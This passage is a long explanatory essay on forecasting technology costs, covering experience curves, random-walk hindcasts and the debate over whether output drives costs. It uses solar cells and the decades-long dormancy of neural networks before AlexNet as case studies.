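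Suppose, as a made-up example, that a technology has become 10% cheaper a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 10%. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. With the correction for correlated shocks, the actual cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 22% and 62% of today's. The cost could therefore reach a given viability threshold on a wide range of dates, even though the technology is well understood. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks, so their forecasts had wider margins.

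Farmer and Lafond also looked for heavy tails, meaning extreme errors that occur more often than a bell curve predicts, and found little evidence of them. Frequent breakthroughs in cost would have produced such errors. This result is in slight tension with the surveys of discontinuities, but those surveys often measured speed or size rather than cost.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law in place of Moore's, relating each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative output. The Wright's law forecasts were only slightly more accurate, even though they used the actual later output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too.

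The two laws give similar forecasts because cumulative output grows much more smoothly than yearly output. Lafond and colleagues showed that if output grows at an average rate *g* with yearly fluctuations of variance *σ*², the growth of cumulative output has a variance of only about *σ*² · tanh(*g*/2). For output growing at 10% a year, that is a twentieth of the original variance. If yearly growth in output typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points, growth in cumulative output differs by only about 2. Cumulative output therefore grows at a nearly steady rate, and they conclude that a forecaster who expects business as usual may as well use the date instead.

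All three studies use much the same database, which draws heavily on chemicals and on experience curves that someone had already chosen to publish. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, which ruled out any technology that nobody was making. The hindcasts therefore measure how predictable costs are once a technology is in regular production, which by definition excludes dormant technologies.

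### Where a smooth curve comes from

Inventors make improvements one at a time and can't schedule them, yet their combined effect often follows a steady curve. McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation based on trial and error. They treat a technology as a set of components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. One such step is moving a box across a room, which a factory might first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

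The simplest version has only one component. Engineers keep trying new versions of it, whose costs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and they adopt a new version only if it is cheaper. If the present cost is *c*, the chance that the next attempt is cheaper is also *c*, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each time the cost halves, the average wait for the next success doubles. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*). This is an experience curve with *b* = 1, in which cost halves with every doubling of attempts.

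Most real technologies improve more slowly, and the model attributes this to connections between components. A new engine may require a new gearbox and a new cooling system. Suppose that changing any one component means changing *d* components in all, and that engineers keep the change only if the group becomes cheaper as a whole. The chance of success is now roughly proportional to *c*^*d*. If *d* is 3, halving the cost makes the next success eight times rarer instead of twice as rare. In the long run the exponent is

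*b* = 1/(*γd*)

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If *γd* is 3, the learning rate is about 21%, close to the typical figure. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate, so a machine with thousands of parts can improve quickly if engineers can change each part without disturbing many others.

In most designs, some components have more connections than others. A highly connected component is hard to improve directly, but it may also improve when engineers work on a different component that affects it. How hard it is to improve depends on the smallest group of components they can change to affect it. The component that is hardest to improve in this way becomes a bottleneck. The others get cheaper while it hardly changes, until it accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves.

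Bottlenecks also affect how smoothly costs fall. In one simulated design with seven components, four tied for the slowest. Their improvements came at different times, so the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another design, a single component was much slower than the rest. The cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded.

The second design resembles a technology with a missing component, because engineers are waiting for one discovery and the trend in total cost is a poor guide to when it will come. The simulated technology, however, always works at some price. This suggests that the two accounts of dormancy may describe the same kind of search, in which total cost falls smoothly when many components share it and in steps when one component dominates.

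The model simplifies by assuming that engineers try things at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and that the overall design never changes. McNerney and colleagues propose testing it by comparing engineers' charts of how components depend on each other with historical learning rates, but *γ* is hard to measure separately. The horizontal axis of their curve is the number of attempts at improvement, which nobody records. Cumulative output is the usual stand-in, but they note that research spending, investment or time could serve instead. The model can therefore explain the shape of experience curves without implying that production drives them.

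A trend that lasts several decades may also depend on a succession of technologies. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, describes the long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many S-curves. Each innovation improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures, and the trend continues only if another innovation is ready to replace it. A forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that successors will keep arriving, even if she can't name them.

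### What lowers the cost of something nobody buys

Dormant technologies pose a problem for the experience-curve model because hardly anyone is gaining the experience that is supposed to lower their cost. Their cost could still fall through sales to buyers who will pay the high price, research that doesn't depend on sales, or advances made in other industries.

The first of these is easier than it sounds, because when makers have produced very little, it doesn't take many orders to double the total. Suppose a device costs $400, most buyers will pay only $100, and its makers have built 1,000 so far. At a 20% learning rate, they must build about 74,000 in total to bring the cost down to $100. Special customers, like the satellite builders and oil companies that bought early solar cells, would have to spend about $10 million to make that happen, which is $3 million more than ordinary buyers would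 have paid for the same units. A government or quite a small niche market could easily afford that.

The extra cost depends heavily on the learning rate. At 10%, the makers would need to build 9 million devices at an extra cost of about $160 million. The early version also has to be worth $400 to some customer. A medical device that works half the time, or a plane that can't carry a passenger, may have no buyers at any price.

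Research can lower a technology's cost even when it has no customers. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies that improved significantly in cost and performance while nobody was producing them commercially. They attribute the gains to creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller, all familiar methods in deliberate research and development. Because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, their cases don't show how common such progress is. Somebody also had to fund the research, and laboratories and governments are more likely to do so when they expect a market eventually.

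That expectation may also explain some experience curves. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a study of chemical products by Sinclair and others, which found that output and falling costs were most closely linked in products that had their own research projects. Sinclair's group argued that output encourages research, because a small saving per tonne is worth more to a company that makes many tonnes. Output would then lower costs through research rather than through practice in production.

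A dormant technology often uses materials, machine tools or electronics that other industries buy in large quantities, and it gets cheaper as those inputs do. The relevant cumulative output is then the supplier's. The makers of a dormant device might do nothing for 20 years and then find that the parts have become affordable, much as cheap paper helped make printing worthwhile.

### Whether output causes costs to fall

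How much of this outside help a dormant technology needs depends on whether its own output really lowers its cost. The causation could run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. William Nordhaus, an economist, showed how badly this can distort an estimated learning rate. In his model, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer present it, cost falls for two reasons: experience, with a true exponent *b*, and outside progress at a rate *a*. Demand grows at a rate *d* for reasons unrelated to price, and also rises by *ε* per cent for each 1% fall in price. (This *d* has nothing to do with the number of connected components.) A researcher who plots cost against cumulative output and ignores outside progress will measure not *b* but

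(*a* + *bd*) / (*aε* + *d*)

A typical experience curve can appear even when production experience has no effect on cost, so that *b* is zero. If outside progress lowers the cost by 4% a year, demand grows by 8% a year at a constant price, and *ε* is 1, the measured exponent is 0.04/0.12, or one third, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%.

Adding a time trend to the analysis should in principle separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. But output usually grows smoothly, which makes the time trend and the experience variable nearly identical and the estimates unstable. Researchers need a case in which output changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

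Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production during the Second World War as a natural experiment. Defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Battlefield needs largely determined what the armed forces ordered, and a board that reviewed their purchases wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so it did not simply increase with time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main cause of the decline in labour, but it fits a time trend as well as it fits experience.

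The researchers assembled three sets of data and estimated the effects of experience and time together. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

| Data | Number of series | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of individual military products | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
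| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time each account for roughly half of the fall in cost. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Economies of scale had little effect once the researchers allowed for experience and time.

The evidence for experience is strongest in the labour data, where the estimate barely changed under different methods, and weakest in the contract prices, where the effect disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend. The margin of error in that test was still wide enough to include their main estimate. They also had to guess how much of each product American factories had made before the war, and under other plausible guesses, time could account for up to about 70% of the fall. They had no product-level figures for research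 spending, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may come from research that grew along with orders.

Some detailed studies of single products attribute less to experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work on Liberty ships, the mass-produced American cargo vessels, which found that most of the apparent learning came from better equipment. Another study found that productivity at the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers stopped growing when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues reply that this result does not hold generally in their data.

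The wartime evidence suggests that output lowers cost but doesn't account for the whole experience curve. This matters a great deal for a dormant technology, which has no sales. Suppose that a product in regular use gets cheaper by 8% a year and that half of this decline comes from its own output. Without sales, it would get cheaper by only 4% a year, and a fourfold fall in cost would take about 35 years instead of 17. A forecaster who applied the trend from a similar product already on the market would predict that fall far too early.

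That calculation is only illustrative, because wartime conditions were unusual. The time trend in the labour data is about 29% a year, much faster than most peacetime technologies improve, and presumably reflects the mobilisation of whole industries. Factories were also mass-producing fairly fixed designs for a guaranteed customer. A dormant technology has no settled design or customer, so its costs may respond quite differently to a first large order.

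### Technologies without a curve

Some technologies don't get cheaper at all. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 include crude oil, petrol, American corn, refined cane sugar, onshore gas pipelines and several industrial chemicals. They also include Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by about 5% a year on average, but too erratically to rule out chance.

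The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, about when solar cells found their first practical use, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States then rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond note that making power stations cleaner and safer costs money, so part of the increase paid for a better product. McNerney's model suggests another possible reason, which is that a nuclear plant has many systems that engineers can't easily change separately. Nobody seems to have tested the model on reactors.

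Over 150 years of records, the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three with no long-term trend, and coal recently cost about what it did in 1890. Mining companies have presumably learned a great deal since then, but they have also had to dig less accessible seams. Under Wright's law, the costs of very old products also fall slowly, because their cumulative output is already so large that it hardly ever doubles. In the wartime data, the only branch whose prices rose was the Quartermaster, which bought common goods such as clothing that factories had made in quantity long before the war.

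These exceptions also affect how far to trust the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies using their full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their error formula therefore applies only to technologies that turned out to improve. About one in five in their collection did not, and the true share is probably higher, because the database consists largely of published experience curves. Forecasters of a dormant technology also have to allow for the risk that its costs will not follow such a curve. In the late 1950s, nuclear power and solar cells had both just found their first users, and neither had a cost record long enough to show whether it would get cheaper.

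## Solar cells, which needed both a discovery and a cost decline

Solar cells found their first users in the late 1950s, more than a century after physicists learned of the effect behind them. In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel noticed that light falling on electrodes in a liquid could produce an electric current. Experimenters found the same effect in solid selenium in the 1870s, and within about ten years inventors were building selenium cells that turned roughly 1% of sunlight into electricity. The next big improvement came in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell with an efficiency of about 6%.

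### Could money have ended the wait before 1954?

By the money test, solar power in 1900 was expensive rather than impossible, since a rich buyer could have generated some electricity with selenium cells. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and the cells converted about 1% of it, so a square metre of them would have produced about 10 watts. A hundred square metres would have produced a kilowatt at midday.

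But more money could only buy more selenium cells, not more efficient ones, and an inefficient cell also raises the cost per watt of the rest of the panel. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that a typical silicon panel in 2012 had an efficiency of 15.2% and cost $1.08 per watt of capacity to make. Materials other than silicon, such as glass, frames and metal pastes, accounted for $0.56 of that. A panel with an efficiency of 1% needs about 15 times the area for the same power. At the same materials cost per square metre, its glass, frame and other non-cell materials would cost about $8.50 a watt, even if the selenium were free. Mass production alone could hardly have made selenium panels compete with power stations, so a more efficient cell was an enabling component for that purpose.

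The missing component may not have been silicon itself. Guerra and Agarwal (2026) note in *Technology (Non-) Emergence* that cells made of copper sulphide and cadmium sulphide also had a technical breakthrough in 1954. The success of two materials in the same year suggests that inventors had previously lacked a general understanding of semiconductors, materials whose conductivity engineers control by adding traces of impurities. Bell Laboratories had gained much of that understanding while developing the transistor. More spending on physics might have produced it sooner, but a backer of solar power in 1900 would have had no reason to pay for research on purifying silicon.

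How quickly people adopted the silicon cell depended on what they wanted it for. Satellite builders were using it within four years, so for them the discovery had removed the last serious obstacle. But Guerra and Agarwal date the takeoff in American solar panel sales to 2010, 56 years after the discovery. Something else must have held back the cell's use for ordinary electricity supply, and price is the obvious candidate.

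### The price since 1956

Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar capacity at $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. No single series covers the whole period to the present, so the table combines their prices with Kavlak and colleagues' estimates of manufacturing cost and the latest European prices from Dardour and colleagues at the International Renewable Energy Agency.

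| Year | Dollars per watt | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1,910 | Price, in 2013 dollars |
| 1980 | 29.07 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 dollars |
| 2001 | 4.08 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 dollars |
| 2012 | 1.08 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 dollars |
| 2013 | 0.82 | Price, in 2013 dollars |
| 2025 | 0.15 and 0.27 | European prices of high-efficiency and two-sided modules, in 2025 dollars |
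| Early 2026 | 0.07 to 0.25 | European prices, from the cheapest type of module to the dearest, in 2025 dollars |

American consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2013 and 2025, so the prices for early 2026 are equivalent to roughly 5 to 18 cents in 2013 dollars. Costs may have fallen less than these prices suggest. Chinese manufacturers had far more factory capacity than they could use in 2025, and Dardour and colleagues report that they often sold modules near or below the cost of making them.

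In proportional terms, more than half of the fall up to 2013 took place before 1980. After adjusting for inflation, the figure in the table fell almost 70-fold between 1956 and 1980, or about 16% a year, and 27-fold between 1980 and 2012, or about 10% a year. The 70-fold fall compares a price with a cost, which exaggerates the decline somewhat. Kavlak and colleagues begin their analysis in 1980 because uses on the ground overtook uses in space around then, and panels on the ground did not have to be as good or as reliable. Some of the early decline therefore came from making a less demanding product.

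### Was there enough output to explain the fall?

At a learning rate of 20%, a 2,330-fold fall takes ln 2,330 / ln 1.25, or about 35, doublings of cumulative output, which is 29 billion-fold growth. The world had installed roughly 140 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels by the end of 2013, so manufacturers would have made only about 5 watts' worth of cells by 1956.

The true total for 1956 is uncertain, but it was probably higher than that. If it was one kilowatt, it doubled 27 times by 2013, and a 20% learning rate would have brought the price down to only about $4.60 a watt, more than five times the actual price. A 25% learning rate would fit the actual price. The usual figure of 20% comes from data that begin in the 1970s, and it seems too low for the earlier years, when the switch from satellite panels to cheaper ones also reduced the price.

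A 20% learning rate has also been too low recently. Installed capacity had reached about 2,950 GW by the end of 2025, and Dardour and colleagues report that more than 500 GW of that was added that year. Capacity had doubled a little over four times since 2013, so a 20% fall per doubling would have reduced the price from 82 cents to about 31 cents in 2013 dollars. Actual European prices were well below that. For complete solar power stations, including wiring and installation, Dardour and colleagues estimate a global learning rate of about 34%. Part of the recent fall may reflect overcapacity rather than learning, in which case the rate will drop when manufacturers return to profit.

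### The buyers who kept the industry going

Satellite builders and oil companies kept solar manufacturers in business while solar electricity was still far too expensive for the grid. The industry also depended on computer chipmakers. Until the mid-2000s, according to Kavlak and colleagues, solar manufacturers mainly made cells from silicon wafers, or thin slices, that chipmakers had rejected as too impure. Before 2000 chipmakers consumed more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, so solar companies could buy this hard-to-make material without paying for an industry to produce it. This worked only while the solar industry was small. Its demand for silicon overtook chipmakers' demand in about 2006, and the price surged until producers built more capacity. By 2012 about 90% of purified silicon went into solar cells.

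The American government became interested in solar power when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, then lost interest when they fell. Guerra and Agarwal collected records of companies, public agencies, electricity suppliers and lobbyists from 1956 to 2020 to find out why the American solar industry took so long to emerge. They found that few companies, equipment makers or government bodies took a sustained interest before the mid-1990s. As late as 2000, fewer than ten American manufacturers made silicon panels.

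By 2010 the federal government and all 50 states had some policy to support solar power. Many states required electricity companies to buy a minimum share of renewable power, and tax credits reduced the price to customers. Guerra and Agarwal argue that this stable support allowed two processes to reinforce each other. Research grants helped manufacturers improve their panels, while guaranteed demand led electricity companies to invest in storage and in grids that could handle intermittent supply. Both developments made further support easier to justify.

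The timing fits this account, but it would also fit if buyers had simply responded to price. On Guerra and Agarwal's figures, solar electricity cost about the same as electricity from fossil fuels by 2012, only two years after sales took off. A buyer who cared only about price would have switched at about that time, or slightly earlier with subsidies. The two explanations are hard to separate in a single country, especially as German and Chinese policies were also lowering the price of panels that Americans could buy. They are compatible, though, since support in many countries helped to lower the price.

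### Why thin film fell behind

Price alone does not explain which kind of solar cell succeeded. Thin-film cells use very thin layers of semiconductors such as cadmium telluride, and need much less material than cells made from silicon wafers. Guerra and Agarwal found that by the time sales took off, thin film was about as efficient as the most common type of silicon cell and produced electricity slightly more cheaply. It also attracted slightly more American manufacturers, with 59 at its peak compared with 54 for silicon. Yet by 2020 silicon accounted for 91% of sales, and 44 of the thin-film companies had left the industry.

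Guerra and Agarwal attribute this mainly to manufacturing equipment. Suppliers to the chip industry already made machines for handling silicon, and they adapted these machines and sold them to any solar company. Thin-film companies used a variety of materials and usually had to develop their own machines, often in partnership with one supplier, so they expanded more slowly, just as electricity companies began to order very large solar farms. Lenders to these projects wanted manufacturers that would still exist in 20 years to honour their warranties. Each thin-film bankruptcy made the remaining companies look riskier and made it more expensive to borrow for projects that used their panels.

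At least one thin-film company, First Solar, expanded quickly despite this obstacle. Still, a forecast that treats cost per watt as the viability threshold can miss other requirements. Thin film had reached a competitive cost, but large buyers also wanted a long guarantee from a company that looked likely to survive.

### What made modules cheaper

An experience curve relates price to output but doesn't show what changed inside the factory. Kavlak and colleagues tried to find out by writing the cost of a module as the sum of silicon, other materials and factory running costs. They divided that sum by the module's power and the proportion of modules that passed inspection, then filled in the formula with data for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

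Assigning shares of the fall is awkward because the variables multiply. A more efficient module saves more money when silicon is expensive, for example, so the effects of changing one variable at a time do not add up to the total. The researchers' solution is to multiply the logarithmic change in each variable by an average of the costs it affects. If a cost component falls from *C*₁ to *C*₂, the average is

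(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (ln *C*₂ − ln *C*₁)

Between 1980 and 2001, for example, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, a logarithmic change of 0.49. The averages for the three components total about $12.30 a watt. Multiplying the two gives about $6 a watt, so efficiency accounts for 24% of the $25 fall in cost. The shares for the whole period from 1980 to 2012 are as follows.

| Change | Share of the fall in cost |
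|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% |
| Lower price of silicon | 16% |
| Less silicon in each module | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% |
| Larger factories | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −4% |

Each change accounts for less than a quarter of the fall in costs, which Kavlak and colleagues suggest may be why costs declined so steadily. McNerney's model of connected components would predict such a steady decline for a design without a dominant bottleneck.

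The researchers then grouped the changes by the kind of activity that produced them. They attributed 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, the small improvements that come from repeating routine production. Most of the rest came from cheap silicon, which the solar industry owed to chipmakers. These shares depend heavily on judgement. For example, the researchers credited larger wafers entirely to research, although factory experience may have helped.

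They also depend on the period. Costs fell by $25 a watt before 2001 and only $3 afterwards, so the earlier years dominate the totals. After 2001, larger factories were the biggest cause of the decline, at 36%, as the typical plant grew from about 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Their share in the earlier years is disputed. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, whereas Gregory Nemet had put it at 46%. Nemet assumed that larger factories reduce every kind of cost, while Kavlak and colleagues assume that they don't reduce the cost of materials.

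The experience-curve model needs only some link between sales and cost, so a learning-by-doing share of 7% does not refute it. Larger sales also justify larger factories and give companies a reason to pay for research. Kavlak and colleagues therefore credit policies that stimulated the market with about 60% of the fall in cost. They reach this figure by adding economies of scale and learning by doing to half of the research share, assuming that companies did about half of the research and did it because of the market. If company research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about 29%. Both estimates also credit policy with market growth that satellites, oil rigs and other unsubsidised buyers would have produced anyway.

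The breakdown leaves out the 24 years before 1980, when cost fell fastest. The causes may have been quite different then, because satellite programmes paid for research and hardly any factories were large enough for economies of scale to matter. The results explain how an established industry cut its costs, but they are weaker evidence about what lowers the cost of a technology that has only just begun to sell.

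### How the 2013 forecast turned out

Farmer and Lafond used their random-walk method to forecast module prices from 2013 to 2030. They had 33 years of data, in which the price fell by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of about 15%. For 2025, their formula gives a central forecast of about 34 cents a watt in 2025 dollars, with a two-in-three chance of a price between 15 and 76 cents and a 95% chance of one between 7 cents and $1.73.

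Both of the 2025 prices in the table, 15 and 27 cents, are below the central forecast but within or at the edge of the two-in-three range. The cheapest modules in early 2026, at 7 cents, are close to the bottom of the 95% range. The forecast did reasonably well, but this is a weak test because the top of the 95% range is about 25 times its bottom. The comparison is also rough, since European prices do not continue the series that Farmer and Lafond used.

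They also estimated when solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical technology whose cost stayed at a third of the modules' 2013 price. Their central estimate was 2024. A third of the 2013 price is about 37 cents in 2025 dollars, and by early 2026 every type of module in Dardour and colleagues' European data cost less than that. Comparing solar with real power stations is more complicated, because modules are only part of the cost of a solar farm. Modules and inverters, which convert a panel's output to the current used by the grid, made up only about 35% of the cost of building one in the countries Dardour and colleagues examined in 2025, so even free modules would now reduce that cost by no more than about a third.

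A separate projection of solar use was much less successful. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation of solar's growth put it at 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The panels in place at the end of 2025 could supply only a few per cent. Farmer and Lafond had tested their cost method on past data, but not this extrapolation. Growth in use also depends on grids, storage and permits, which don't get cheaper as more panels are made.

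### One technology, two phases

The history of solar cells fits the missing-component model until 1954 and the experience-curve model afterwards, at least for electricity on the grid. Which model seems right depends on when the history starts. Gross and colleagues start at Bell's 1954 silicon prototype and count 55 years to wide use in Germany, all after the discovery. Had they started with the selenium cells of the 1880s, they would have counted more than 120 years, including about 70 without an adequate cell.

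Manufacturers still needed discoveries after 1954, and research produced more than half of the fall in cost after 1980. But no single one of those advances was indispensable, whereas before 1954 no comparable set of improvements could have made a 1%-efficient selenium cell competitive with a coal power station.

Forecasters could have gone wrong in either phase. Someone in 1900 who correctly guessed that a good cell would arrive in 1954 might have expected solar power stations soon afterwards, about half a century too early. Someone in 1930 who plotted the falling cost of selenium cells might have projected a date for cheap solar power, without realising that selenium cells were unlikely ever to become cheap enough. By 1980 a forecaster had a working product and more than 20 years of prices. She could reasonably extrapolate the cost, but only because the necessary discovery had already happened.

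## What held back neural networks until 2012

Neural networks were dormant for about 25 years, and even at the time AI researchers disagreed about why progress was slow. Scientists had built networks with a single layer of artificial neurons in the late 1950s, but these could do little, and nobody had an efficient way to train deeper ones until backpropagation. This method measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight (each adjustable number) would affect that error. Several people invented it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in a 1986 paper.

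In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. Such a network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights. Banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques by the mid-1990s, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that it once read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

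Wide adoption followed AlexNet, a convolutional network that Hinton and two of his students entered in a 2012 contest for labelling photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet's missed the right label 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the best rival team. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries in 2012 used deep learning (networks with many layers), but almost all did a year later. Wide adoption therefore began 26 years after the popular version of backpropagation and 23 years after the digit reader. Cheque processing sustained the technology in the meantime, much as satellites sustained solar cells.

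### Slow computers or missing theories

In the 1970s, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec and his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, each held a view close to one of the two models of dormancy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow even for basic vision.

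Moravec made his case most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he argued that AI improves as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. In computer vision, 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed feature detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

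Moravec argued that AI had made so little progress while computers improved enormously because AI researchers' own machines had not become faster. Computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because the field had more researchers, each with a cheaper machine. In the 1950s AI centres had the largest computers in existence. By the early 1980s many groups were buying $100,000 machines, by the middle of the decade they were buying $10,000 workstations, and in 1990 the same speed cost $1,000. After that there was little reason to buy anything cheaper, so speed rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

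On this account, a forecaster has to track the budget of a typical project as well as the price of computing. If the price falls a thousandfold but projects also spend a thousand times less on computing, each project can buy only as much computing as before.

Moravec also estimated how much computing power human-level performance would require. He calculated that a computer needed 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the requirement at 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that before 2030.

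### Could a bigger budget have ended the wait?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if faster computers drove progress, funders could have sped it up by dismissing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of laboratories to the other 1% would have multiplied the computing power of those remaining by 100, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error. He also thought that the field's entire computer spending over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer.

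Expensive computers weren't always much faster in practice, either. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, an expensive computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer delivered 20.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had all improved with faster computers, but many researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems that they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got far more computing power. Hanson's objection weakens Moravec's claim about AI as a whole, but it matters less for neural networks, whose main successes up to 2012 were in vision, handwriting and speech.

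A rough calculation shows how far out of reach AlexNet was in 1989. LeCun's network that year had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images, and a workstation took three days to make 23 passes through them. AlexNet had 60 million weights and 1.2 million images. If the computing required grows in proportion to both numbers, each pass took about a million times as much, which would have kept the 1989 workstation busy for about 360 years. Even a thousand workstations, perfectly coordinated, would have needed more than four months for each of the many passes.

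No realistic budget could have paid for the computing power to train AlexNet in 1989, so a rich funder would not have been enough. But the price of computing power, which its designers would have lacked, had been falling for decades, and extrapolating that trend did not require discovering a new principle.

### An old method on a new chip

More direct evidence for the falling-cost account came two years before AlexNet. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether plain backpropagation failed in deep networks or only needed more training time. They ran it on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that draws video game graphics by doing many simple calculations at once. This was about 40 times as fast as using an ordinary processor.

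The researchers trained five networks, with 1.3 to 12.1 million weights, on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. They used a traditional S-shaped response curve for each neuron and avoided convolution and other refinements. The network with the most weights misread 35 of the test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records, 0.39% and 0.40%, had needed more complicated methods.

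Training that network took 114.5 hours. It would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed, and about ten years on the processors of the late 1990s, which were at least 20 times slower still. The researchers concluded that hardware progress might matter more than advances in algorithms.

They did rely on one newer idea. Before each pass they rotated, stretched and warped the training digits, using a warping technique from 2003. The network rarely saw the same image twice as a result, and they credit this with preventing it from memorising its examples. Reading digits is also a fairly easy task, and a much smaller network had already reached an error rate of 0.70% in 2003. The experiment therefore shows that backpropagation could train deep networks, but not that it would have been enough for photographs.

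The same group soon moved on to harder images. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that convolutional networks trained on GPUs had the best published results on three benchmarks. One was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, on which the error rate was 19.51%. Neural networks were therefore already benefiting from GPUs before AlexNet.

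Video-game players had paid for the development of graphics chips, so neural networks benefited from another industry's output, as solar manufacturers did when they bought chipmakers' rejected silicon. Until 2007, though, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations, and early attempts to train networks this way gained only modest speed. CUDA, a programming platform from the chip company Nvidia, removed that requirement. A forecaster tracking the price of ordinary processors would probably have missed the change.

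### The candidates for a missing component

The missing-component account starts from a real defect in early deep networks. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a factor that depends on the weights and on the slope of each neuron's response curve. The logistic, a common S-shaped curve, has a slope of at most 1/4. If every layer multiplied the signal by 1/4, ten layers would shrink it about a millionfold, and the earliest layers would hardly learn.

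Researchers later chose starting weights that keep the signal at a useful size, and replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, *x*) and has a slope of 1 for any positive input. Dropout addresses memorisation by switching off a random selection of neurons each time the network sees an example, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. AlexNet used both ReLUs and dropout.

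For a while, pre-training was the leading candidate for the missing component. Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, an undated lecture summary, blamed the decline of deep networks on a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights. He proposed to solve both problems by first training a network on unlabelled data, then using backpropagation only to adjust the result. But Cireşan and colleagues trained deep networks without this step, and Hinton later said that backpropagation could work without it. Pre-training still helped when labelled data were scarce, but it had substitutes, so it was not the missing component.

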